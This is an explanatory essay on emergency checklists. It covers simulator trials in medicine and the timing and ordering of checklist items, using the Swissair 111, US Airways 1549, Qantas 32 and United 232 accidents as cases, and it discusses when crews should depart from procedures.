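Later simulator trials found effects of very different sizes. In *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (2021), teams carried out 38.8% of the emergency interventions without checklists and 85.7% with them. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study on a simulated surgical ward in which a written aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. The gain was much smaller in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, where 80 teams of trainee doctors handled 240 emergencies. The aids reduced missed steps by nine percentage points,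 a relative drop of 15%, which implies that teams with an aid still missed about half of the steps. Teams picked the wrong aid in 4% of cases.

*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) found that checklists sped up only one of the ten interventions timed, giving glucose (P = 0.03). The researchers ran 100 simulations at 22 primary care centers in southern Sweden, using each center's own equipment. Staff had to treat an unconscious patient with very low blood sugar and a patient whose heart stopped after a wasp sting. The researchers did not correct for making ten comparisons, so the glucose result could easily be chance.

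The videos show why the lists did so little. Staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly 28 out of 37 times, often because they held it upside down or left the cap on. In nine of 49 cases they had trouble finding the glucose. An item that reads "give adrenaline" reminds people to act, but the staff in these centers mostly needed practice with the device. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in teams' first scenario to 96 seconds in their second, which came after feedback and a chance to handle the equipment. All the teams had also just heard a 40-minute lecture covering much of the same material, which may have narrowed the gap between those with lists and those without.

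Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants know that an emergency is coming and that the lists are in the room. In practice, hospitals may have such aids but use them inconsistently, according to *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025).

### The arithmetic of an emergency

An emergency checklist helps only if the crew reaches the item that matters while it still matters. Suppose that item is number k on the list. The crew needs some time, F, to recognize the problem and find the right list. It then needs the times t₁, t₂ and so on to carry out each item up to and including the decisive one. If T is the time before the damage becomes irreversible, the list helps only when

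F + t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ < T

In an emergency, only the checklist items listed before the needed action delay it. The delay includes the time spent doing those items as well as reading them, and the Swedish teams lost most of their time doing them. In 60% of the low-blood-sugar cases, more than a minute passed between the order for glucose and the injection.

The decisive item differs from one emergency to the next, so designers can't simply put it first. If an aircraft fills with smoke, the source might be any of several systems. Suppose that isolating system A takes 10 minutes and stops the smoke in 60% of cases, while isolating system B takes 1 minute and stops it in 30%. In the cases that the list can fix, a crew that starts with A, the more likely source, stops the smoke after 10.3 minutes on average, compared with 7.7 minutes for a crew that starts with B. The best order ranks the steps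 by their chance of success divided by the time they take, which can put quick steps early even when they are less likely to work.

Pilots can carry out some actions while they work through the rest of a checklist. Turning toward an airport takes seconds to begin, and one pilot can keep reading while the aircraft flies there. If the list takes 20 minutes and the nearest runway is 12 minutes away, a crew that decides to land at the beginning can be on the ground after 12 minutes, with the list unfinished, while a crew that decides only at the end will land after 32. Deciding to land also helps wherever the smoke is coming from, so by this reasoning it belongs near the top of a smoke checklist, but in 1998 it was the last item on the one that Swissair's MD-11 crews used.

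### Swissair 111

On September 2, 1998, Swissair Flight 111 was flying from New York to Geneva with 229 people on board when its pilots smelled something odd in the cockpit. A fire had started above the ceiling, most likely when an electrical arc ignited the cover of an insulation blanket. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had no smoke detector there, and regulations did not require one. The times below come from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight fire leading to collision with water*.

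| Minutes after the smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The first officer remarks on an unusual smell |
| 2:36 | Smoke is visible in the cockpit, after a first wisp had disappeared |
| 3:37 | The captain asks for a diversion and names Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind |
| 4:58 | The crew chooses Halifax, about 56 nautical miles away, and begins to descend |
| 10:16 | The crew decides to dump fuel before landing |
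| 11:55 | The captain confirms working on the air-conditioning smoke checklist |
| 13:07 | The crew turns off the cabin power switch, the first item on a different smoke checklist |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14:04 | The crew declares an emergency |
| 15:03 | The flight recorders stop |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the sea off Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board |

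According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report*, the crew had three smoke checklists: one for smoke from the air conditioning, one for smoke of unknown origin, and one for clearing smoke out of the aircraft. Swissair taught its pilots to use the air-conditioning list only if they were certain the smoke came from there, and otherwise to use the unknown-origin list.

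The pilots attributed the smell to the air conditioning less than two minutes after they noticed it. The captain asked whether that was the source, and the first officer agreed. They had some reason to think so. The smoke probably came in through a gap near an air vent, little of it was visible, and a flight attendant they called in had smelled nothing in the cabin. Pilots throughout the industry believed they could tell electrical smoke from air conditioning smoke, because electrical smoke was supposed to be acrid and sting the eyes. But people are poor at identifying the source of a smell, and the Board concluded that nobody could make this distinction reliably.

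Air conditioning was also a less likely source of the smoke than an electrical fault. Boeing later reviewed the smoke events reported between 1992 and 2000 and, on the MD-11 and the similar DC-10, traced 51% to electrical faults and 21% to air conditioning. When a crew couldn't identify the source, mechanics usually found an electrical one. Flight 111's pilots did not have these figures, but they knew that smoke from the air conditioning had rarely been an immediate danger, and their checklist for it did not call for an immediate landing.

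In 1993 the manufacturer merged the two lists in its operating manual, since the steps for air conditioning were already part of the unknown-origin list. Swissair had a sensible reason for keeping them separate. The longer, unknown-origin list removes electrical power and air supply from many systems, which makes the aircraft harder to fly, and Swissair did not want crews to do that for a harmless fault in the air conditioning. The separate list saved some crews from a risky shutdown, but it meant that every crew had to diagnose the problem first.

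### Eleven minutes

The unknown-origin checklist typically took 20 to 30 minutes. Its main step was turning a rotary selector that cut off part of the aircraft's electrical and air systems at each of three positions. After each turn the crew had to wait to see whether the smoke thinned. Swissair's instructors told pilots that the air in the aircraft took about five minutes to change completely, so waiting at all three positions could take 15 minutes. No manual or checklist gave the five-minute figure. To save time in simulator training, instructors ended the smoke as soon as the pilots selected the first position, so pilots practiced the checklist without learning how long it could take.

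The autopilot failed about 11 minutes after the crew confirmed the smoke, and this was the first known effect of the fire on the aircraft's systems. A crew that started the checklist for smoke of unknown origin as soon as it confirmed the smoke would have been between a third and just over half of the way through it by then.

Finding and starting a checklist also took several minutes. About seven minutes after the smell appeared, the captain told the head of the cabin crew that a checklist was about to begin. By then the captain had talked to controllers and put on an oxygen mask, and the first officer had taken over the flying. The approach charts for Halifax were in a bag that neither pilot could reach from their seat until a flight attendant moved it closer to the captain, almost nine minutes after the smell appeared. The recorders show no sign that the pilots completed any item on the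 air-conditioning checklist. They may have done the first item, turning off the fans that recirculate cabin air, but the recorder did not track that switch.

Switching off cabin power, the first checklist item the pilots are known to have completed, also stopped the recirculation fans, which had been drawing air above the ceiling toward the back of the aircraft. With the fans off, that air flowed forward to the cockpit. Systems began to fail 24 seconds later, though the fire was already well established and they would have failed soon anyway. The switch also turned off the cabin's emergency lights, and for a while the flight attendants prepared for landing by flashlight.

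The aircraft was too heavy for a normal landing. About ten minutes after the smell, when the aircraft was about 25 nautical miles from Halifax airport, the crew agreed to turn south, away from the airport, and dump fuel over the sea. Swissair taught crews to dump fuel on the way down in an emergency and land overweight if necessary, but to fly to a suitable area first if there was time. The pilots chose the second method because they thought they had a fault in the air conditioning. They also knew that the cabin crew was in the middle of serving a meal, and a rushed night landing at an unfamiliar airport seemed more dangerous than a delay.

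### Whether Flight 111 could have landed

The investigators found that, from any point after the first smell, an approach and landing at Halifax would have taken longer than the fire allowed. Choosing a different checklist and spending less time on fuel would therefore not have let the crew land in time.

To reach this conclusion, they calculated the fastest possible emergency descent using the actual winds and aircraft weight. The best moment to start it was 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the smell, three seconds after the captain's first call for a diversion. If the descent had started any later, the aircraft would have been too high and too close to reach the runway without extra turns. On this ideal path, the autopilot would have failed about five nautical miles from the runway, and the recorders would have stopped when the aircraft was about 700 feet above the runway. The aircraft would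 have come to a stop about 16 minutes after the smell.

The margin is narrower than the conclusion suggests, since the calculated flight would have crossed the start of the runway only 36 seconds after the recorders stopped, and the real aircraft stayed in the air for more than five minutes after that. But the calculation assumed a fully working aircraft and pilots who needed no time to decide. Real pilots would have been flying the last few miles at night on small standby instruments, with smoke in the cockpit and their main displays gone. They would also have had to recognize the fire within four minutes, from only a smell and a little smoke. An ordinary crew could not have landed in time, though a perfect one might have.

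Flight 111 is strong evidence that the checklist was too slow for a growing fire, but it does not show that a better checklist would have saved the aircraft. The Board doubted that a single merged list would have made the pilots start sooner, because they did not consider the smoke enough of a threat to finish even the short list. Starting the long list immediately would not have put the fire out either, since the fire probably no longer needed its electrical source by the time smoke reached the cockpit. The Board could not say whether the pilots would have made an emergency diversion earlier if preparing to land had been among the first items.

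Other accidents are stronger evidence against a slow list than Flight 111 is. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Timely Detection, Response Improve Outcomes of In-flight Fire Fighting* (2001) reproduces the Board's table of 15 fires inside large aircraft between 1967 and 1998, including Flight 111. On average, about 17 minutes passed between the first sign of fire and the end of the flight. In 12 of the 15 cases the crew had less than 20 minutes, which would have been too little time to finish even the quickest version of Swissair's list. Only one crew had more than 30 minutes.

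The Board left out fires that ended in a safe landing, so the table shows how fast the worst fires grow, not how much time a typical crew has. Some of the crews it left out escaped by landing early. In 1996, smoke detectors went off in the cargo compartment of a DC-10 freighter, and the crew landed and got out before the fire destroyed the aircraft. An early landing isn't always enough. In 1980, a Lockheed L-1011 landed in Saudi Arabia about 20 minutes after a smoke warning, and all 301 people on board died.

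### US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese less than two minutes after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Sullenberger took the controls and called for the checklist for the loss of both engines. First Officer Jeffrey Skiles was reading out the first item about 40 seconds after the birds hit. Airbus had written the three-page list for a failure at cruising altitude, above 20,000 feet, where a crew has many minutes to glide and try to restart the engines. One early item specified a speed of 300 knots, the best speed for a restart, and Skiles remarked that they did not have it. They would have had to dive to reach it, and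 the river was less than 3,000 feet below.

The restart attempts could not have worked, because the birds had wrecked the inside of the engines. But no cockpit instrument showed the pilots this damage, and each attempt used up some of their remaining time. They completed about a third of the checklist, according to the NTSB's 2010 report on the accident. They never reached the steps for landing on water, which came at the end. One of these was to press a button that closes the valves and openings below the waterline. Missing this step did little harm, since the impact tore a far larger hole in the rear of the aircraft.

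Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, within about ten seconds of the strike and before calling for the checklist. The crew never reached that item on the list. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome because it kept the aircraft supplied with power. An A320's flight controls are electronic, and with full power they stop a pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the wings stall. This protection mattered during the slow approach to the water.

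In the formula, T was about 210 seconds, which was too short for the crew to reach the decisive item, starting the power unit, by following the list. Sullenberger did it from memory. His judgment was good, but the case is a poor argument for improvising in general, since accident reports describe many steps that crews did from memory and got wrong. Whether pilots should reorder a procedure at all is an old dispute in aviation. The case is better evidence that the item belonged near the top of the list, because starting the power unit takes seconds, does no harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, and helps regardless of why the engines stopped.

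The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It also asked for guidelines on designing emergency checklists, covering the order of critical items, the time a list takes, and ways for a crew to leave a list, or part of one, that does not fit the situation. Having many lists to complete can also take up a crew's time, as on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, whose pilots spent most of an hour working through fault messages after an engine burst.

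### Redesigning the smoke checklist

In December 2000, while still investigating Flight 111, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada issued five recommendations. One was that a crew with smoke of unknown origin should prepare to land without delay. Another was that regulators should make sure crews can finish the checklist for such smoke quickly enough to keep a fire from starting or spreading. The board's *Deficiencies in in-flight odour/smoke checklists* (2000) records what became of the checklist recommendation over the next 22 years.

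Airbus merged three smoke procedures into one in 2002. In 2005 an industry group sponsored by the Flight Safety Foundation published a template for a single checklist covering smoke, fire and fumes that no alarm has detected. Boeing used it for a combined list for its airliners in 2007. Barbara Burian, a research psychologist at NASA, opens *Checking the Checklists* (2016) by crediting Flight 111 with doing more to prompt this change than almost any earlier accident.

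The template moves the decision to land from the end of the list to the beginning. It opens with a reminder that a diversion may be necessary. The crew puts on masks and goggles if needed, and the pilots make sure they can talk to each other and to the cabin. They then carry out a few quick steps, chosen by the manufacturer, that deal with the most likely sources. The crew starts flying to the nearest suitable airport unless the source is obvious and they can put it out at once. According to *Checklists and Procedures for Non-Alerted Fire/Smoke/Fume Events*, the crew searches for the source, one system at a time, only after starting the diversion. If the runway is close, the crew skips the search.

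The number of items on an emergency checklist matters less than which items come before the decisive one. If a crew is 12 minutes from a runway and faces a 20-minute search for the source of smoke, starting the diversion before the search cuts the time to landing from 32 minutes to about 12, even if the list is no shorter. Swissair had tried to save crews time by fitting each procedure on one page, but it had to print parts of its list for smoke of unknown origin below the recommended size, which made them harder to read in a smoky cockpit.

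The template also lets pilots rely on what they can see, whereas Swissair's pilots had to deduce the source of a smell to choose between lists. Its main branch depends on whether the pilots can see the source and put it out. If they aren't sure, they treat the answer as no and divert. Swissair crews who were unsure were also meant to use the stricter list, but the pilots of Flight 111 were sure and were wrong. They would have been less likely to misjudge whether they could see the source, since nobody on that flight ever saw where the smoke came from.

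Even with merged lists, a crew can still choose an engine-failure checklist when the main danger is smoke, or encounter smoke halfway through another list. The NTSB (2026) describes a crew that had begun the checklist for a severely damaged engine when white smoke filled the cockpit, so thick that the first officer could not clearly see the captain. They put on their masks and went back to the list. Swissair also made putting on a mask a memory item, to be done at the first sign of smoke, but Flight 111's pilots did it more than five minutes after the first smell.

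People can fail to complete even a short, familiar checklist item. In August 2024 the crew of a flight from Perth saw hot air and smoke coming from the cockpit vents and started the smoke checklist. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2025), the first officer had trouble with the oxygen mask and did not put it on, and the crew did not switch off the left bleed air system, which carries hot compressed air from the engine. The Swedish clinics had the same trouble with their injectors.

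### What the redesign cost

Most smoke in aircraft never becomes an uncontrolled fire, so most crews that divert early would have been fine if they had flown on. The Canadian board had reported by 2000 that diversions had become more frequent since Flight 111. Each one costs the airline money and strands its passengers, and the Flight Safety Foundation lists commercial pressure and company culture among the reasons crews might hesitate to divert. Diverting also carries risks, since the crew may have to descend in a hurry, land above the aircraft's normal weight limit, or use an unfamiliar airport.

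Whether early diversion saves lives depends on how rare the dangerous fires are. The Board gave no rate and said only that such fires are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 5,000 cases of unexplained smoke is a fire that will bring the aircraft down, and that diverting at once saves half of those aircraft. Airlines would then make 10,000 diversions for each aircraft saved, and the policy would reduce crashes overall only if fewer than one diversion in 10,000 caused a crash. Early diversion is still probably safer, because airliners land at unfamiliar airports and above their normal landing weight without much trouble, while a growing fire is nearly always fatal if the crew stays in the air. The case is weaker over an ocean, where the nearest runway may be two hours away and only searching for the source can help in time.

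Merged lists bring back the problem that Swissair wanted to avoid, because a crew with a trivial air conditioning fault may switch off equipment it needs. The template limits this by leaving the major shutdowns until after the diversion begins, so a crew that is about to land may never get to them. But a crew that does reach them must fly toward an unfamiliar runway with those systems off, even though the cause may be only a smell from an oven.

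Nobody has shown that the new lists save aircraft, because fires in flight are too rare. Accidents are also too rare for anyone to have run a trial of normal checklists. Researchers have instead checked what the new lists contain. A NASA study of seven North American airlines, cited in the Canadian board's file, found that by 2016 their smoke checklists largely matched the template. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Smoke, Fire and Fumes in Transport Aircraft* (2018) notes that procedures and equipment had changed since 2007 and that people had continued to die in fires in flight. Those deaths don't count for or against the template, because the society's summary does not state which of the crews had a list based on it or enough time to use one.

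The template is still voluntary. In 2018 Canada's transport department promised to survey airlines that fly foreign-built aircraft about whether they had adopted it, but the department dropped the plan in 2022. The Board closed its file in 2023, relying on the NASA study, changes by manufacturers and what it called a "cursory review" of their checklists.

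## Emergencies no checklist foresaw

A crew can follow a quick, well-ordered emergency checklist perfectly and still miss a danger that no item on it addresses. Sometimes this coverage gap exists because nobody has written a list for the situation, as when a DC-10 lost the hydraulic power to all its flight controls in 1989. Sometimes a list exists but rests on assumptions that don't hold, like the engine-failure list on US Airways 1549, which Airbus had written for a crew at cruising altitude. And sometimes a crew has dozens of lists, each correct for the fault it covers, that conflict with one another or arrive all at once, as happened on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010.

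Manufacturers can't write a checklist for every emergency. In the FAA-funded review *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to search them all. According to Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history*, the Airbus A380, which Qantas was flying, has 22 systems. Covering every pair of failed systems would take 231 lists, every group of three would take another 1,540, and every possible combination would take more than four million in total. Manufacturers therefore write most lists for single faults and leave the crew to combine them.

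### Qantas 32

On November 4, 2010, Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, at 7,000 feet, the crew heard two bangs. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), a turbine disc in the inner left engine had come loose and burst after an oil fire. One large piece went through the wing and a fuel tank, where it started a brief fire that the pilots did not know about.

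The debris damaged about 650 wires. Airbus had run the wiring for some systems along two separate routes so that one break would not disable them, but fragments cut both. The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the slats on the front of the wings, automatic control of engine thrust, part of its braking and the ability to dump fuel. The outer left engine kept running, but the crew could no longer shut it down.

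The ECAM display ranked the faults by urgency and showed the steps for each. Captain Richard de Crespigny flew the aircraft while First Officer Matt Hicks worked through the steps. Airbus's rules require a crew to finish one procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent one interrupts.

Popular accounts disagree about the number of messages. David Evans, a senior check captain who was also in the cockpit, gives 43 in the first minute and about ten more afterwards in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 engine emergency*. The notes to Airplane Geeks Podcast's *QF32 A380 Uncontained Engine Failure* mention a hundred checklists in the air. The ATSB lists 17 kinds of warning that the crew recalled, some of which cover several messages, such as "multiple fuel system messages". The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and ran long after the landing, so the investigators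 had no recording of the emergency. They reconstructed the sequence from the aircraft's computers and the pilots' memories.

| Minutes after the engine burst | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | ECAM shows an overheated turbine, then many other faults |
| 1 | The crew makes an urgency call to air traffic control |
| 9 | The crew opens the engine display to check whether ECAM is working properly |
| 17 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern |
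| 36 | The crew finishes the list of messages and starts reviewing the state of the aircraft |
| 44 | The crew starts the auxiliary power unit to try to restore electrical power |
| 87 | The aircraft leaves the holding pattern |
| 106 | The aircraft lands at Singapore |

The pilots considered returning to Singapore at once or climbing, but chose to hold at about 7,400 feet because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel. They told controllers they needed about 30 minutes and asked for a holding area within 30 nautical miles of the airport. The first round of procedures took about 50 minutes, which seems to include part of the review that followed the messages.

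Holding was not obviously right. The crew of Swissair 111 had run out of time, and the Qantas pilots could not know how long a damaged wing that was leaking fuel would last. But landing immediately was also dangerous, because the plane was about 40 tonnes above its maximum landing weight and the pilots had not tested the controls and did not understand the condition of the brakes. Staying close to the airport made it easier to change their minds, and the pilots recalled reviewing the decision often. The safe landing doesn't prove that they judged the odds correctly, since the same choice would have looked reckless if the fuel had caught fire.

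### Judgments the lists did not make

The pilots had to use their judgment from the first message. The overheat procedure told them to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, ECAM showed an engine fire for a second or two, went back to the overheat message and restarted the 30 seconds. Hicks had started a stopwatch, so the crew knew when the original 30 seconds were up and shut the engine down.

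The fuel messages later became the hardest to deal with. The crew had begun one fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure, but ECAM then displayed several more fuel faults. The second officer went into the cabin, where an off-duty Qantas pilot pointed out the leak on the seat-back view from the tail camera. From the lower deck the second officer saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. The crew decided against any further transfer because the pipes and tanks might not be intact. Evans recalled that the pilots did not want to open valves into a visibly damaged wing. No single fuel procedure could account for such damage, because each was written for a system that otherwise worked.

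By declining the transfer, the crew accepted a small, known problem to avoid one that might have been much worse. According to Evans, the decision left one wing nearly ten tonnes heavier than the other. In a simulator the following year, pilots kept control at every imbalance they tried and rated the effect as minor.

An application on the cockpit's computers calculates how much runway a landing needs. It multiplies the normal distance by a factor for each failed system and adds a safety margin for imperfect flying. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the margin again for every failure, but above that weight it applied the margin only once. The pilots first entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight, and the application returned no result because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. If the margin were 10%, for example, applying it nine times would multiply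 the distance by about 2.4.

When the pilots entered the actual weight, which was higher, the application showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. Evans recalled instead that the crew removed three or four minor failures until the calculation worked. In both accounts, the pilots looked for why the application had given no result instead of concluding that they could not land. The ATSB warned that a crew that took such a result at face value might stay in the air too long or fly to a more distant airport. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of a 4,000-metre runway. Airbus later calculated that it could have stopped in 2,300 metres with full braking throughout.

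The pilots also tested how the aircraft handled before relying on it near the ground, first with manual checks in the holding pattern, then again on the approach each time they changed the flaps or landing gear. De Crespigny credited this idea to a study of El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter that lost both engines on its right wing near Amsterdam in 1992. Its crew could keep the aircraft circling, but lost control when they tried to land. The crash killed the crew and 39 people on the ground. An aircraft that flies well at one speed may not fly well when it slows down, and a crew that finds this out at 4,000 feet can speed up again.

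After the landing, the outer left engine would not stop. The crew tried its master switch, the fire button, the extinguishers and some circuit breakers, while fuel ran out of the wing beside brakes at 900°C. The pilots ran the evacuation checklist, but still had to judge whether passengers were safer inside or outside. An American study found that 8% of people in emergency evacuations were injured, and 2% were seriously injured. At those rates, an evacuation would have injured about 35 of the 440 passengers, nine of them seriously, though the rates include injuries from the emergencies themselves, such as smoke inhalation. Passengers who slid down would also have landed near spilled fuel and a running engine.

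The crew kept everyone on board, with the cabin crew ready at the doors, while firefighters covered the fuel with foam. Passengers began to leave by a single set of stairs about 50 minutes after landing, and the last got off about an hour later. Firefighters finally drowned the engine in foam roughly three hours after landing.

The checklists did not cover an engine that won't stop, but the problem was foreseeable. The ATSB found four earlier cases, the first in 1982. In 1993, firefighters in Tahiti stopped an engine on a Boeing 747 with water and foam. Yet emergency services at the Singapore airport had no procedure for stopping such an engine, and international guidance for airport firefighters did not include one.

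### Too many correct messages

The procedures guided the crew through most of the routine work, including shutting down the engine, checking the hydraulic pumps and lowering the landing gear by gravity. They also put the faults in a sensible order and led to a status page that listed what had stopped working. Evans said that with messages arriving so fast, the crew's only course was "the discipline of following the ECAM". The ATSB concluded that the crew had followed standard procedures, so the flight is a poor example of pilots abandoning the checklist.

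It also shows the risk of dismissing a message that looks wrong. ECAM showed faults in a hydraulic system that the right-hand engines powered, although all the visible damage was on the left. The pilots wondered whether ECAM itself had failed. They compared the warnings with the engine and hydraulic displays and, after some discussion, decided to carry out the procedure. Airbus later told investigators that every message had reflected a real condition of the aircraft.

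Messages that are each correct can still be useless together. Evans recalled a message to move fuel forward from the tail to correct the aircraft's balance, followed by one that transfer from the tail was unavailable. ECAM ranked the messages by urgency but did not check whether the aircraft could still carry out the steps. In 2013 Airbus released a software update that makes the tail tank's availability more prominent.

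The volume of messages also took up time and attention. Evans counted about 53, so the crew spent an average of roughly 40 seconds on each in the 36 minutes before the status review. One fuel page stayed open for eight minutes while they worked out what it meant. Some fuel procedures they had already completed reappeared after a fuel computer reset.

Meanwhile the cabin crew were trying to call the cockpit on the emergency line to report a visible hole in the wing, but the pilots took the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the cabin manager, Michael von Reth, was also facing so many alarms that he told his staff to assume a reported fault was false unless they could see that it was real. During the long wait on the runway, the cabin displayed a false order to evacuate, and an experienced attendant had to tell a colleague to ignore it.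 The rule worked in the cabin, where staff could look around them, but it would have been dangerous in the cockpit, because the pilots could check the hydraulic system only through its sensors.

### Why the crew coped

The aircraft kept flying steadily. De Crespigny levelled off immediately after the bangs, and the autopilot still worked, so he could fly while the first officer dealt with ECAM. Most of the aircraft's control surfaces had their own electrically powered actuators, which made the loss of a hydraulic system much less serious than on older aircraft. The weather was good, and an airport with a 4,000-metre runway was close by.

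The crew had five pilots instead of the usual two. De Crespigny was undergoing a routine check that day, so a check captain in training was on board, supervised by Evans. There was also a relief pilot. Together the five had more than 72,000 flying hours. The extra pilots inspected the wing, spoke to the passengers, worked on the landing calculation and questioned decisions.

Nobody knows how much the extra pilots mattered. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, either taking longer or dropping less important tasks, without endangering the flight. Evans expected the same result from a normal crew, and de Crespigny went further, saying in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016) that any Qantas crew would have succeeded. These opinions are untested. The simulator sessions after the accident examined how the aircraft handled, not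 how pilots dealt with the messages, and Evans said that Qantas could not recreate the event in its simulator. Two pilots would have had the same faults to clear, with nobody free to walk back and look at the wing.

De Crespigny gives much of the credit to his decision to ask what still worked on the A380. In his book on the flight, which *Learning from Success* quotes, he describes growing tired of reacting to ECAM and remembering how the flight director Gene Kranz, after the explosion on Apollo 13, told his team to work out what was still working on the spacecraft. He told Flight Safety Australia that you can "build yourself basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left". That Cessna needs two wings and enough engines, fuel, electrical power and brakes.

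This is a good idea because the list of faults was long and growing, while the list of things needed for a landing was short and stayed the same. Answering "can we stop on this runway?" also requires considering the brakes, slats, weight and thrust reversers together, whereas ECAM had covered them in separate procedures. The evidence that it helped is mainly de Crespigny's recollection that the crew's stress fell. The recorded data fit his account. After the 44th minute, the crew spent about half an hour opening system displays by hand, which the ATSB took as an effort to learn what was damaged and what still worked. But they did this after finishing the ECAM messages, so they used the new question in addition to the procedures, not instead of them.

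### United 232

On July 19, 1989, a disc in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst during cruise. As on Qantas 32, the debris cut systems that were meant to back each other up, but here it disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls, so the pilots could no longer steer with the controls. No checklist covered this because the designers had assumed that all three would never fail together.

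The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the two wing engines, with help from an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger. They kept the aircraft in the air for about 44 minutes and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where it broke up while landing. The ATSB counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

A checklist can only list actions that someone already knows will work, and there was no reliable one for the emergency on United 232. In simulator trials afterwards, other DC-10 pilots tried to land with the same damage, and the NTSB concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for it. The United crew's improvisation saved 185 people, but nobody could have turned it into steps that the next crew could follow to a safe landing. On Qantas 32 the controls still responded, so the pilots could use ordinary skills on an unusual combination of faults.

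Regulators responded to United 232 mainly by changing how manufacturers design aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to study how far the fragments had spread, and in 1997 the FAA revised its guidance on protecting aircraft from burst engines. Manufacturers had to trace the paths fragments might take and show that the chance of a catastrophe was low enough. The European version of this guidance applied to the A380.

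The new method also had a gap, because apart from a limited allowance for small debris, it examined only one large piece of disc at a time. On Qantas 32, several pieces flew in different directions and cut both the main and backup wiring. The ATSB asked the American and European regulators to study the damage and revise the guidance again. The A380 landed safely even though the damage exceeded what its designers had modelled, which suggests that spare capacity can help in cases that nobody analyzed.

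### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Pilots can also get into trouble in emergencies that have a well-known procedure. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. All 18 responded correctly every time when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not practiced. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* adds that they took longer to respond when they were surprised.

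The pilots knew what to do in each of these emergencies, so the study is evidence about how well they recognized them. A crew that does not realize the aircraft is stalling won't begin the stall procedure, however well it is written. The perfect scores in the familiar version also suggest that ordinary tests can mislead. Landman (2018) points out that regulations require pilots' regular simulator checks to use standard scenarios, which are fairly predictable. An airline whose pilots all pass these checks has learned little about how they would respond to a surprise, much as a hospital learns little from a record showing that every team completed its checklist.

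This was a small study of pilots on one type of aircraft. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so a real surprise may have a larger effect. In 2009 Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling the nose up, although the standard recovery is to push it down.

Unforeseen emergencies are hard partly because a surprised pilot has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which takes effort and reasoning when stress makes both harder (Landman, 2017). The pilot may end up confused or settle on a new explanation that is also wrong. Varied practice seems to help. In a later experiment by Landman, pilots who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in an unexpected situation than those trained in the usual way, while the groups performed about equally in the control tests.

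A well-known medical counterpart is the death of Elaine Bromiley in England in 2005. Soon after she received an anesthetic for a routine sinus operation, her airway closed, and experienced doctors could neither insert a breathing tube nor get enough oxygen into her through a mask. Guidelines for this emergency call for making an opening in the front of the neck. A nurse fetched the equipment for this, but the doctors kept trying to insert the tube, and Bromiley died 13 days later. They had a procedure but either did not recognize in time that it applied or did not act on it.

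Checklists that start from a symptom rather than a diagnosis, such as the crisis checklist for unexplained low oxygen and aviation's redesigned smoke checklists, are a partial remedy. They can even cover a cause their writers never thought of, provided the first steps are safe and useful whatever the cause. On United 232, the only such steps were keeping the aircraft level and heading for an airport.

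## When to follow a procedure and when to depart from it

The pilots of Qantas 32 followed nearly every procedure that the aircraft displayed, but refused to move fuel through a damaged wing. They had to judge when to follow a procedure and when to depart from it. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), which later researchers have built on, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that procedures fail in two ways. People keep following a procedure that no longer fits the situation, or they adapt it and the adaptation goes wrong.

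### Dekker's two failures

Dekker describes a double bind in which investigators can blame people whether they follow a procedure or depart from it. Organizations often respond to an accident with more rules or stricter enforcement. Dekker expects this to make people more likely to follow a procedure when they should depart from it, because people under pressure to comply want more evidence before departing, and collecting it takes time they may not have.

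The case against relying on compliance alone rests on four premises. The strongest is that accident statistics can't show how dangerous departures from procedure are, because they leave out how often crews deviate on flights that end safely. A 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, but Dismukes and Berman counted about 15 deviations per ordinary flight. Suppose that crews deviated on 80% of accident flights. If they also deviate on 80% of safe flights, deviating has no connection with accidents. If they deviate on only 20% of safe flights, the odds of an accident are 16 times as high when they deviate.

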